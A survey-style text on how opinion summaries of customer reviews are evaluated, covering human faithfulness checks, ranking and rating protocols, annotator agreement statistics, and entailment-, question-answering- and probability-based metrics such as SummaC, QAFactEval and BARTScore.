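MeanSum did worse than its rival in every comparison, and a much larger share of its sentences had no support, so the ranking seems reliable. The percentages are much less reliable. Three teams checked MeanSum's summaries of Yelp businesses and found full support for 23%, 28% and 42% of sentences. Their figures for no support were closer together, at 34%, 41% and 38%. The teams used different annotators and did not all use the same businesses, which could explain some of the spread. But the pattern suggests that annotators can recognise invented content fairly consistently and have more trouble telling full support from partial support.

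Copycat's full support on Amazon also rose from 38% to 46% between two evaluations by the same three authors, who set the same requirements for workers both times but used 32 products in the first and 20 in the second. Since scores can shift this much between evaluations, the three-point difference between FewSum and Copycat means very little, and the authors describe the two systems as on par.

### Human-written summaries fail too

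Summaries that people write in their own words also fail this check fairly often. In the human summaries of Yelp businesses, 12.8% of sentences had no support in the reviews, compared with 11.6% in the human summaries of single product aspects.

Some of these failures are real. Bražinskas and colleagues print a summary whose human writer complains of waiting "well over 30 minutes" for food at a chain restaurant, but the longest wait given in any of the eight reviews is 20 minutes. Chu and Liu had asked the Yelp writers to sound like reviewers, which may well have encouraged them to make up such details, since an annoyed reviewer would naturally say how long the food took.

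Other failures are annotator errors. The general product summaries in the AceSum evaluation consist of sentences that people copied from the reviews, so every sentence should be fully supported. Annotators chose full support only 88.4% of the time and no support 4.6% of the time. A copied sentence can lose its meaning out of context, but many of these answers must come from people who overlooked the original. AceSum's own no-support rate of 8.0% therefore looks considerably better when compared with 4.6% instead of zero.

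Human writers may also know things that aren't in the source. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries in the SciNews collection scored below those of all five language models when only the source document counted as evidence, but the order reversed when web pages also counted. Outside knowledge is a weaker excuse in a summary of reviews, which should report what the customers wrote even if the writer knows the restaurant.

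### One review is enough

In the hotel example, the summary "The rooms were dirty" is fully supported because one guest wrote it, so it scores 100%, the same as "The rooms were clean. It was noisy at night."

*Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (2022) explicitly counts "The rooms were large" as factual even if five reviewers found the rooms small and three found them large. The researchers rate separately whether a summary conveys the more popular view. This rule is reasonable for catching invented claims, but to find out how common an opinion is, annotators would have to check the sentence against every review, as in the ReviewNLI labels.

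The rule also allows contradictions. The FewSum paper quotes a Copycat summary of a medical supplier whose staff are "extremely rude and helpful". One customer had complained of rude employees and another had praised the woman at the front desk, so the reviews support both halves. The next sentence is a recommendation of the supplier, and the last is a promise never to use it again. Some reviewers were delighted and others were furious, so an annotator who checks each sentence separately could pass them all, even though the summary is useless to anyone choosing a supplier.

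Summaries from newer models are also harder to check because they often include claims about how common an opinion is. GPT-3.5 wrote that "a few reviewers" disliked a hotel's location when only one had. On a strict reading, the number is part of the claim, so the sentence is partially supported at best. But annotators have to count to notice the error, and Bražinskas and colleagues don't mention counting in their instructions. This problem was rare with older systems, which mostly imitated individual reviewers.

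### Crowded sentences and empty ones

FewSum's summary of the same medical supplier puts four complaints into one sentence: horrible service, rude staff, long waits and unhelpful representatives. The answer would be partial support whether one or three of these were invented. A third of the answers for Copycat on Amazon are partial support, and this percentage doesn't show how much of each sentence was wrong.

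The obvious remedy is to check each claim separately. The GPT-3.5 researchers had the model split compound sentences into separate judgements before an automatic check. Human annotators could work from the same kind of list, though they would have many more items to judge. They might also be more accurate, since Zhang, Feng and Zhou found unsupported claims in some sentences that people had accepted.

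Vague sentences have the opposite problem. The restaurant summary that Suhara and colleagues showed their annotators includes "So good!" and "Will definitely be back." Almost any positive review supports the first, and one reviewer had written nearly the same words as the second. Each counts as much towards the percentages as the sentence about sauces and cheeses. A system could therefore raise its score by replacing specific statements with general praise, which would make its summaries worse. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* reports that many of AceSum's hotel summaries are very generic, and that such statements are easy to support from a large number of reviews.

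Recommendations are a borderline case. Anghinoni and Sanchez found that GPT-3.5 recommended a pendant that no reviewer had explicitly recommended, apparently because the reviews were positive overall. Annotators would disagree about whether this is a fair inference or an invention, and the definition of support does not resolve the disagreement.

### What is missing from the summary

A summary that says only "Parking is free" also scores 100%. The annotator judges only the sentences in the summary, so the score doesn't reflect that it leaves out the clean rooms and the noise. An extra sentence can never improve a perfect score, so the safest way to keep one is to omit any complaint that the reviews might not support.

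The check also does not measure relevance, so an accurate sentence about a keyboard's price counts as supported even if the summary was meant to cover its noise. When AceSum and a T5-based system summarised one aspect of a product, the reviews fully supported slightly more of the T5-based system's sentences (57.3%) than AceSum's (54.2%). But annotators in a separate test found that 42.5% of the T5-based system's summaries did not discuss the requested aspect at all, compared with 12.4% of AceSum's.

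### Larger collections and newer models

The check is practical only while annotators can read all the reviews. Amplayo, Angelidis and Lapata applied it to products with ten reviews each and left out their hotels, which had 100 reviews each, or roughly 16,000 words per hotel. *OpinioRAG*, which also summarises large collections of hotel reviews, included no formal human evaluation because long texts are hard to check by hand. It used automatic measures, a language model as judge, and some manual inspection of examples.

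*Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* (2025) included human judgements of summaries by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Crowdworkers read a set of reviews and two summaries, then chose the summary with the higher percentage of opinions that the reviews supported. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. For sports shoes, the Llama summary beat the human-written one for nine out of ten products, but it beat the GPT-4o summary for only two.

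This is easier than marking every sentence, but it yields only a preference, which doesn't show how much either summary invents. To keep the work manageable, the researchers also showed the workers only a random 20% of the reviews for hotels and shoes. If three of a hotel's 100 reviewers mention a broken lift, there is about an even chance that none of the three is in the sample. A summary's correct mention of the lift would then look invented.

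## Ranking and rating whole summaries, and how far annotators agree

Annotators have to compare a whole summary with the whole set of reviews to see whether it leaves out the main complaint or presents one guest's remark as the general view, because checking one sentence at a time won't reveal either problem. Researchers ask them to pick the best and worst of several summaries, choose the better of two, or score each summary from 1 to 5.

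### Picking the best and the worst

In best-worst scaling, an annotator reads several summaries of the same reviews and names the best and the worst. A summary's score is its best votes minus its worst votes, divided by the number of people who judged it. Suppose ten people compare three summaries of the hotel in the earlier example:

| Summary | Best | Worst | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
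| "The rooms were clean. It was noisy at night." | 8 | 0 | 2 | (8 − 0) ÷ 10 = 0.8 |
| "Parking is free." | 2 | 3 | 5 | (2 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.1 |
| "The rooms were dirty." | 0 | 7 | 3 | (0 − 7) ÷ 10 = −0.7 |

To score a system, researchers add up the votes for all its summaries. They often multiply the result by 100, so it runs from −100 (always worst) to 100 (always best).

The scores in a comparison always add up to zero, because each annotator gives one best vote and one worst vote. This would be true even if all three summaries were made up, so a high score shows only that a summary was preferred to the others, not that it is good. Suhara and colleagues asked which summaries of Yelp businesses were most informative. OpinionDigest scored 21.2, MeanSum 14.2, and LexRank, an older program that copies the most central sentences from the reviews, −35.4. On hotel reviews LexRank scored −5.8, but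 its summaries may have been no more informative there, since one of the two texts it was compared with was a real customer's review instead of a summary by MeanSum.

Annotators who must pick the best and worst summaries can't avoid a decision by giving every summary a 4. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) measured how much this helps. They had four systems summarise 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Mechanical Turk workers either rated the factual consistency of each summary from 1 to 5 or picked the most and least consistent of the four. The researchers then split the annotations in half and checked whether the systems' scores were similar in both halves.

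On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation between the halves was 0.46 for ratings and 0.88 for best-worst scaling. On XSum, the figures were 0.93 and 0.90. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the quality of the summaries. Most CNN/DailyMail summaries received a 4 or 5, so the ratings hardly separated the systems, whereas the XSum summaries varied much more. A correlation across only four systems is unreliable, but the explanation makes sense. It matters for opinion summaries because recent language models also get mostly 4s and 5s.

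### Choosing between two summaries

Hosking and colleagues used pairwise comparisons to evaluate HIRO, a system that finds groups of review sentences expressing popular opinions and has a language model summarise them. Crowdworkers saw 50 reviews of a hotel or product, followed by two summaries. They judged which summary "accurately reflects the balance of opinion" in the reviews, and which was more detailed, more coherent, and better overall. They could also answer that there was no difference.

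The question about balance is closer to what a customer needs than a check for support is. Under the instructions, several reviews should also back up each statement. "Parking is free" would therefore count against a summary if only one guest had mentioned it, although it would pass a sentence-by-sentence check for support.

The summaries came from six sources: HIRO, two earlier systems, the language model Mistral 7B without HIRO, human writers, and a customer review chosen at random. Workers compared all 15 pairs of sources on 20 hotels and products, with three workers per comparison. This gave 900 judgements, or 60 per pair.

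HIRO beat the other systems on all four questions, and all its leads were statistically significant except the one over Mistral 7B in coherence. However, Mistral received only eight randomly chosen reviews, while HIRO could draw on all of them, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing opinions well from the benefit of having more reviews.

HIRO and Mistral also beat the human summaries. For hotels, this is some evidence that people struggle to summarise a hundred reviews. For products, it proves little, because the human summaries came from professional review websites. Their writers may never have seen the customers' reviews, so we have no reason to expect the summaries to match the balance of customers' opinions.

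Annotators can easily judge one pair of summaries, but judging every pair takes a lot of work when there are many systems. Comparing the 14 systems in OpinSummEval, Shen and Wan's collection of human ratings, would take 91 pairs for every business. Best-worst scaling takes less work because annotators who name the best and worst of four summaries settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two.

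### Scoring from 1 to 5

Ratings need no comparison at all, and annotators can give separate scores for separate qualities. In OpinSummEval, two annotators rated 14 summaries of each of 100 Yelp businesses on four dimensions, for a total of 11,200 scores:

- Aspect relevance: whether the summary covers the aspects that the reviews mainly discuss.
- Self-coherence: whether the summary avoids contradicting itself.
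- Sentiment consistency: whether it "aspect-wisely captures the main sentiment in the reviews".
- Readability: whether it is fluent and informative.

None of OpinSummEval's dimensions is faithfulness or an adequate substitute for it. Suppose a summary correctly reports the clean rooms and the noise, then adds that the pool is lovely, although no guest mentioned a pool. Sentiment consistency barely applies, because the reviews contain no sentiment about the pool to compare. For aspect relevance, the sample scale in the guidelines gives a 3 to a summary that includes unimportant aspects. A summary would probably get a 3 for the invented pool, but also for free parking that one guest did mention, so the score wouldn't distinguish an invention from a minor true detail. High scores in OpinSummEval therefore indicate that a summary covers the right topics with the right sentiment, but they are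 weak evidence that it contains no inventions.

For their collection SummEval-OP, Siledar and colleagues had three raters score 13 summaries of each of 32 Amazon products on seven dimensions: fluency, coherence, relevance, faithfulness, aspect coverage, sentiment consistency and specificity. Faithfulness requires every piece of information to be "verifiable/supported/inferred from the reviews only". Sentiment consistency requires the summary to "accurately reflect the consensus sentiment" on each aspect it discusses.

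GPT-4's summaries averaged 4.96 for faithfulness, the highest of any system, but only 3.52 for relevance, compared with 4.25 for the weaker ChatGPT-3.5. Siledar and colleagues attribute the low relevance score to GPT-4's tendency to include every detail. A single overall score would have hidden this problem. Checking only whether the source supports each detail would also have missed it, because trivial details can be accurate.

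The human-written summaries averaged 3.98 for faithfulness, lower than the average for each of the nine large language models. This fits the earlier finding that annotators can't trace some sentences in human summaries to any review. Siledar and colleagues caution against concluding that the models write better than people in general, because the writers had to imitate a customer review.

### How to measure agreement

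If two annotators give the same summary very different scores, at least one of the scores is a poor guide to the summary's quality. The simplest measure of agreement is how often annotators give the same answer, but they can agree often by chance. If two annotators each passed 90 out of 100 summaries at random, they would still agree on about 82 of them, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

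kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If these two people agree on 84 summaries, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, which is hardly better than chance. If each had passed only half of the summaries, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 84 matches would give a kappa of 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

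In its original form, kappa handles two annotators and treats every mismatch alike, so a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators and can count larger gaps more heavily:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

The expected disagreement is what we would see if we shuffled all the scores among the summaries. Alpha therefore depends on both how closely the annotators agree and how much the summaries differ. Suppose two people rate three summaries, and we measure disagreement as the average squared gap between scores.

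| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | 5 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 4.00 | 0.83 |
| All good | 5 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.53 | −0.25 |

The two people differ by the same amounts in both rows, but alpha falls from 0.83 to below zero when all the summaries are good. This helps explain why Tang and colleagues found an alpha of 0.04 for 1-to-5 ratings on CNN/DailyMail, where most summaries were good, and 0.22 on XSum, where their quality varied. With best-worst scaling, alpha was 0.16 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.25 on XSum.

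Annotators agreed more under both methods when they could express finer differences. Using a scale from 1 to 10 raised alpha for ratings to 0.13 and 0.30. Letting annotators also record the size of the gap between the best and worst summary raised alpha for best-worst scaling to 0.29 and 0.31. Even then, they disagreed a great deal about individual summaries.

Researchers often describe agreement in words, but they use those words inconsistently. Shen and Wan print a scale on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". Siledar and colleagues call an alpha of 0.50 moderate, while *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* calls an alpha of 0.54 "high". The latter comes from three annotators who compared 30 pairs of human-written meta-reviews, which summarise the expert reviews of a scientific paper.

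### The agreement figures for review summaries

The two annotators of OpinSummEval reached a kappa of 0.91 for aspect relevance, 0.83 for sentiment consistency, and 0.78 for both self-coherence and readability. Krippendorff's alpha gives almost the same values. This agreement is high for a five-point scale, especially since the guidelines let annotators apply their "own detailed criterion".

The procedure accounts for part of this. Annotators worked in batches of ten. After each round, the researchers calculated kappa for every batch, and the annotators redid any batch below 0.61. Between rounds they could discuss and refine the guidelines, but Shen and Wan forbade them to discuss which score to give. This kept one annotator from simply adopting the other's scores.

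Repeating only the batches with low agreement raises the average even if the annotators learn nothing, because batches that scored low by chance are redone while those that scored high by chance are kept. The published figures describe the ratings left after this process, so a new pair of annotators rating the summaries once should expect lower agreement.

Siledar and colleagues report agreement before and after their raters discussed the scores. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) used the same procedure and the same seven dimensions, with three raters, 50 products and 14 summaries per product.

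| Dimension | SummEval-OP, before | SummEval-OP, after | Multi-source summaries, before | Multi-source summaries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Faithfulness | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Aspect coverage | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Sentiment consistency | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
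| Specificity | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Annotators agree well on faithfulness in both collections. Siledar and colleagues explain that raters can settle faithfulness and coverage by checking the reviews. Shen and Wan give the same explanation for their annotators' high agreement on aspect relevance and sentiment consistency. But sentiment consistency was among the dimensions with the lowest initial agreement in SummEval-OP, although raters can check it against the reviews too.

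Sentiment may be hard to judge because checking the reviews is only the first step. To judge whether a summary has the right sentiment about a hotel's rooms, a rater has to find every comment on the rooms, decide which side prevails, and then decide how heavily to penalize a mistake. Judging faithfulness often requires finding only one matching comment. If so, people agree least on whether a summary takes the right side when reviewers conflict, which is the question that distinguishes opinion summaries from other kinds.

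Before discussion, raters' scores differed more on faithfulness than on fluency, even though alpha was higher for faithfulness (0.63 against 0.55). Two raters typically differed by 1.13 points on faithfulness and 0.80 on fluency (these are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large gaps). Alpha was probably higher for faithfulness because the systems varied far more in it, from an average of 1.38 for the oldest to 4.96 for GPT-4, while nearly all of them were fluent.

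### What discussion adds and what it hides

Siledar and colleagues had the three raters discuss any rating on which two of them differed by at least two points, until all three scores were within one point of each other.

Discussion can correct mistakes. If a rater calls a statement about free parking unsupported because they missed the one review that mentions it, a colleague can point to that review. Raters can also discover that they apply a definition differently, for example when they disagree about whether "guests found the rooms dirty" overgeneralises from a single complaint.

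However, the rise in alpha from 0.50 to 0.80 is poor evidence that the raters found the right answer. The rule removed every large disagreement, so alpha would have risen even if they had merely compromised. Suppose they gave a summary 5, 5 and 2 for faithfulness. They could end with 5, 5 and 4 or with 3, 3 and 2, and a confident rater could pull the group toward either result. Both satisfy the rule and show equal agreement, but the first averages 4.7 and the second 2.7.

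Final scores also do not show which summaries were hard to judge. If a summary says that a restaurant is overpriced and the reviewers are split on this, the raters' initial disagreement may be the most informative result. If the raters later agree on a 4, that score cannot be distinguished from a 4 they agreed on from the start.

The higher figures can then be a misleading standard for automatic metrics. Siledar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 as a human benchmark for faithfulness. They calculated it from the scores after discussion, comparing each rater with an average that includes that rater's own score. Before discussion, the average correlation between two different raters was only 0.65.

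A better practice is to measure agreement from the independent scores and use discussion only to settle the final ratings. *LOOMSUM* (2026), which concerns summaries of documents containing both text and tables, does this. Its three annotators gave identical scores in 69% to 75% of cases, depending on the dimension, and stayed within one point of each other in 75% to 81%. In the remaining 19% to 25%, at least two annotators were two or more points apart, and only the most extreme of these cases went to discussion. Siledar and colleagues would have discussed them all, but to their credit they published their initial figures, so readers can tell how much the discussion changed.

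### When one sentence is wrong

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues found that people's verdicts on whole summaries often matched the average of language models' sentence scores better than the lowest score. They conclude that people tend to average across sentences instead of applying the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful.

Another possible explanation is that the lowest score is very sensitive to the models' mistakes. If a model wrongly rejects 10% of faithful sentences, a completely faithful eight-sentence summary has only a 43% chance of passing, while its average score falls only to about 0.9. The lowest score could therefore match human verdicts poorly even if every annotator had applied the strict rule perfectly.

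Zhang and colleagues anticipated this and calculated how often a model could err before the comparison became unreliable. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news summaries, and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, which consists mostly of answers to questions. For the other two collections, DiverSumm and HaluEval, the comparison remained reliable as long as the model did better than random guessing. They then labelled 492 sentences themselves and estimated that the models erred on between 10% and 29% of sentences, depending on the model and the collection, which was below the limit in every case.

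These estimates rest on only 25 summaries per collection. In Zhang and colleagues' detailed results, all five 95% confidence intervals for AggreFact-CNN extend above the 17.5% limit, and three of the five for AggreFact-Other extend above the 32.2% limit, although they write that the intervals stay below these limits. The models' mistakes could still explain the result in both collections.

The labels are a bigger problem. The average did better for all five models on HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, but nobody judged the HaluEval summaries, so we can't learn from its labels how people judge. *HaluEval* (2023) had ChatGPT write false but plausible texts and pick the most convincing ones. The collection counts these as unfaithful and the original human summaries as faithful. On AggreFact-Other, the annotator found 54% of the sampled sentences too fragmentary or unclear to label. For two of the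 models, the *highest* sentence score fitted the labels there better than the average did. Surely no annotator calls a summary faithful because one sentence is, so this collection looks like a poor test of any rule.

On the remaining datasets, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the average correlated better with the labels than the lowest score did for three models out of five. For the most accurate model, the correlations were 0.41 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest score on AggreFact-CNN, and 0.41 and 0.40 on DiverSumm. Even some of these labels don't record anyone's overall impression. In one source of AggreFact-CNN, people had marked the individual words that were wrong, and the compilers then failed every summary with a marked error. Zhang and colleagues show in a simulation that a gap of 0.03 could appear on AggreFact-CNN even if 60% of the labels came from averaging, so a small gap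 neither rules out the bias nor establishes it.

The manual check is more persuasive. The annotator confirmed 10 of the 13 flagged sentences from AggreFact-CNN that people had passed. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, but according to the article their manager was six games away from winning the title. Other confirmed errors were leftovers from a web page, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news, which a reader might reasonably ignore. All five models agreed that a summary had at least one unfaithful sentence in only 2% of the AggreFact-CNN summaries that people had passed. Since the models also miss errors, the true share is probably higher.

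A follow-up study suggests that checking each sentence doesn't entirely solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 sentences that people had already labelled, most of them from summaries of meetings and other long texts, and split each into about five small claims. In all ten comparisons, the average claim score matched the sentence labels better than the lowest claim score did. They rechecked 20 suspicious sentences and found errors in nine. One of these described a resolution as passing with unanimous support, when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

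None of this evidence comes from product reviews. It gives good reason to suspect that a single invented detail can survive in an otherwise accurate opinion summary, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Raters using the 1-to-5 scale can at least take off a point for such a detail. Siledar and colleagues told their raters to penalise any unsupported information but didn't specify how much to deduct for one invented sentence, so an average of 4.5 doesn't show what share of the summaries contain nothing invented.

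### Experts, crowdworkers and customers

Siledar and colleagues hired three Master's students who had written papers on opinion summaries or were working in the field. They avoided crowdworkers because earlier research had found that non-experts can give very different ratings from experts and agree less with one another. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) likewise reports that, in a well-known set of ratings of news summaries, experts agreed with one another much more closely than crowdworkers did about which systems wrote the most relevant summaries.

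Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, though. People who work on the same problem have probably read the same papers and learned the same idea of a good summary. All three of Siledar and colleagues' raters were men aged 21 to 30, and those in the multi-source study were male students aged 24 to 32. They may well be better than a typical customer at finding an unsupported statement. There is less reason to trust their sense of what is important in reviews of, say, face cream or children's clothes. For faithfulness in the sense of support, experts are the better choice. For relevance, it would make sense to ask some people who might buy the product. (People who hold a personal view on a public question raise different problems, which a later section discusses.)

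Crowdworkers are also inconsistent with themselves. Tang and colleagues asked 43 workers to repeat their annotations a week later, without warning them in advance. On the five-point scale, a worker's rating of the same summary changed by 0.92 points on average. Some of the disagreement between annotators must therefore come from carelessness, fatigue or indecision rather than different standards.

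### Too much to read

The annotators' workload probably makes this worse. In OpinSummEval, each annotator read eight reviews per business, which is manageable, but then gave 56 scores for that business and 5,600 in total. Shen and Wan noticed that summaries with the best or worst score on one dimension tended to score similarly on the others. This may be because good systems are good at everything, but a tired annotator who lets one strong impression influence all four scores would produce the same pattern.

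Reading the reviews was the main burden on workers in the HIRO evaluation. After pilot studies, Hosking and colleagues chose to show 50 reviews as a compromise between reliability and effort, and limited each worker to five comparisons. Fifty hotel reviews contain about 8,000 words and take more than half an hour to read at a normal pace, so workers were instructed to skim them for frequent opinions and advised to use the browser's search function to find relevant passages.

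Skimming the reviews is probably enough to notice that a summary praises a hotel most guests disliked, but it is a poor way to tell whether 15 or 25 of the 50 guests complained about noise. That difference could decide which summary better reflects the balance of opinion. Searching for "noise" would help, but it would miss a guest who wrote that the bar downstairs kept her awake until three.

Fifty reviews are also only a sample, since the products had 560 on average. An uncommon opinion could therefore look invented, like the broken lift in the previous section.

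### Two or three annotators

Shen and Wan used two annotators partly because agreement is harder to reach with more. They point out that the number of pairs to reconcile grows much faster than the number of people. Two annotators make one pair, three make three, and ten make 45. This is a good argument only if everyone has to agree. If researchers average independent scores, an extra annotator adds another set of ratings but nothing to reconcile.

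Adding annotators can make average ratings considerably more accurate. Before discussion, two raters in SummEval-OP typically differed by 1.13 points on faithfulness. If their errors were independent and about equally large, each rater was off by roughly 0.8 points, and the average of three was off by roughly 0.46. With ten raters, the error in the average would fall to 0.25. Three raters could easily put two summaries of the same product in the wrong order if the summaries differed by half a point.

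Comparisons between systems are much more reliable, because the errors partly cancel out over 32 products. On the same assumptions, a system's average would be off by less than 0.1. That is precise enough to separate GPT-4, which scored 4.96 for faithfulness, from the human writers, who scored 3.98, but not to separate the language models Solar-10.7B, ChatGPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, which scored 4.72, 4.71 and 4.66. Averaging also doesn't remove a mistake that all three raters share, such as believing that one complaint justifies writing "guests complained". Rating more products would make the average more precise without correcting that mistake.

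## Automatic metrics that compare the summary with the reviews

Adding raters makes human scores more accurate, but every new rater has to read the reviews. A program can quickly compare a summary with a hundred reviews and needs no reference summary. Most of these programs come from research on news, so disagreement between reviewers causes problems for every kind of metric described here.

### Entailment: finding the best evidence for each sentence

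"The rooms were spotless" entails "The rooms were clean", contradicts "The rooms were dirty", and is neutral towards a statement about the pool. Researchers train classifiers on large collections of labelled sentence pairs to predict the probability of each relation.

Early attempts to check summaries this way failed, with one classifier doing barely better than random guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blame the length of the texts. The classifiers had learned from single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole articles. In one example, a classifier put the probability that an article entailed a three-sentence summary at 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence. SummaC avoids this by splitting both texts:

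1. Pair every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary, and record the probability of entailment for each pair.
2. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest probability.
3. Average these values over the summary.

For the same article, the highest values were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scored 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence it would have scored 0.985.

Keeping the highest value means that one guest's review is enough to support a statement in the summary. This makes more sense for a news article, where one sentence is usually enough to establish a fact. The table applies the method to the hotel example, treating each review as one sentence. The probabilities are made up but typical of a confident classifier.

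| Reviews | "The rooms were clean." | "The rooms were dirty." | "The pool is lovely." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that call the rooms clean | 0.97 each | 0.01 each | 0.01 each |
| One that calls them dirty | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| One that doesn't mention cleanliness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Score (highest value)** | **0.97** | **0.97** | **0.01** |

The metric detects the invented pool, but it gives the one dissenting reviewer's opinion the same score as the majority's. A summary that said both "The rooms were clean" and "The rooms were dirty" would also get 0.97.

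In *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5*, Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett use a classifier to compare the claim "The room was warm" with twelve sentences about a hotel, on a scale from −1 for contradiction to 1 for entailment. "The room was very cold" scores −1.00 and "We found the room warm and cozy" scores 0.98, so the claim as a whole gets 0.98. A complaint that the room felt like an oven in summer scores 0.97. The complaint does entail that the room was warm, but a reader who takes "warm" as praise would be misled.

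Laban and colleagues also built a version, SummaC-Conv, that doesn't depend on a single value. It sorts the probabilities for each summary sentence into bins and computes a score from the number in each bin. With five bins, "The rooms were clean" would give the counts 2, 0, 0, 0, 6 and "The rooms were dirty" would give 7, 0, 0, 0, 1, so the counts can distinguish the two sentences. But the model was trained to weigh the bins on news summaries with artificial errors, where there was little reason to give a summary sentence a higher score for having six supporting sentences than for having one.

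It worked poorly on hotel reviews. Bhaskar and colleagues tested it on the claim that a hotel was close to restaurants and shops. The five strongest pieces of evidence all scored 0.55, and the five weakest scored 0.52 or 0.53. The weakest included a complaint about paying for ice, but also a guest's remark that there were restaurants across the street. Bhaskar and colleagues went back to the simpler version.

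### Asking both texts the same questions

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an article reports that the Knicks beat the Rockets, but the summary says they beat the Bucks. The metric selects a noun phrase from the summary, "the Bucks", and a language model generates a question with that answer: "Who did the Knicks beat?" Another model answers the question from the article, returning "the Rockets". A third model compares the two answers and gives them a low score of 0.20. The final score is the average over all the questions.

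Two safeguards deal with bad questions. The program discards any question that it can't answer from the summary, because the question is probably faulty. If it can answer a question from the summary but not from the source, the score is zero. Without these safeguards, accuracy on a validation set of news summaries fell from 77.5% to 67.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

The second safeguard sometimes penalizes true claims. One summary correctly said that a band would perform two shows, but the model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable from the article, so the claim scored 0. If the program had forced the model to answer, the model would have output "Twisted Sister" and the claim would have scored 0.80.

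In the hotel example, the summary "The rooms were dirty" yields the phrase "the rooms" and a question such as "What was dirty?" One review contains the answer "the rooms", so the sentence can get a full score, as with SummaC. Asking "How were the rooms?" wouldn't solve the problem, because the model returns a single answer and nothing in the procedure makes it choose "clean", which six reviews support, over "dirty", which only one supports.

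Noun phrases are also poorly suited to opinions, which people often express with adjectives and verbs. Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Evaluation of Review Summaries via Question-Answering*, therefore add adjectives, adverbs, and verbs with their subjects and objects. Their metric, RunQA, takes its questions from a human-written reference and looks for the answers in the machine summary, without using the reviews.

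In one example, the reference describes a purse as well designed in appearance but not in usability, and smaller than advertised. The machine summary includes "I love this purse!" and describes the purse as a bit small but a perfect size. When the model is asked in what respect the purse is well designed, it finds "appearance" in the reference and "perfect size" in the summary, which don't match. It finds no answer about usability in the summary. When asked how big the purse is compared with the advertisement, it finds "smaller" in both. The summary therefore gets credit for the size and loses points for leaving out the criticism.

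RunQA tests coverage because its questions come from the reference. A summary could add an unsupported claim about a lovely pool without lowering its score, since no question would cover it. QAFactEval draws its questions from the summary, so it misses omissions. If a summary leaves out the noise at night, QAFactEval generates no question about noise.

Huang and Zhang tested RunQA on the Amazon collection, assuming that a human summary should score higher than one by Copycat. RunQA scored the human summary higher in 92% of 180 comparisons, ROUGE-1 in 68% and BERTScore in 54%. The 92% is probably too high, because for each human summary the researchers chose whichever other reference gave it the higher score, then scored Copycat's summary against the same one. They did this for every metric, though, so RunQA's lead is still some evidence in its favour.

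### How probable is the summary?

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, start from the idea that a good summary is one that a language model would be likely to write after reading the source. They use BART, a model that takes in one text and produces another a token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The program feeds BART the reviews, then goes through the finished summary and records the probability that BART gives to each token:

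BARTScore = Σ wₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source, yₜ is the token at position t, and wₜ is its weight. Yuan and colleagues weight all tokens equally, and their program reports the average per token. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. Other versions of the metric use a reference instead of the reviews, but only the source-to-summary version is meant to measure faithfulness.

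This metric has an advantage over SummaC when reviewers disagree. BART processes all the reviews together, so if six guests wrote "clean" and one wrote "dirty", it may well give "clean" a higher probability. But the score is an average, so one word has little effect on it. Suppose BART gives "clean" a probability of 0.6 and "dirty" 0.1. The logarithms are −0.51 and −2.30, a difference of 1.79. In a summary of 40 tokens, writing "dirty" instead of "clean" lowers the score by about 0.045 (ignoring any effect on later tokens), which differences in style could easily outweigh.

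Copying raises the score much more. Shen and Wan computed BARTScore for their 14 systems on Yelp reviews. LexRank, which copies sentences from the reviews, scored −0.440, far above every other system. GPT-3.5 scored −1.803, although human raters preferred it to LexRank on all four dimensions. Copied text is highly probable given its source and usually supported by it, but one customer's sentence may still misrepresent the other seven customers' opinions.

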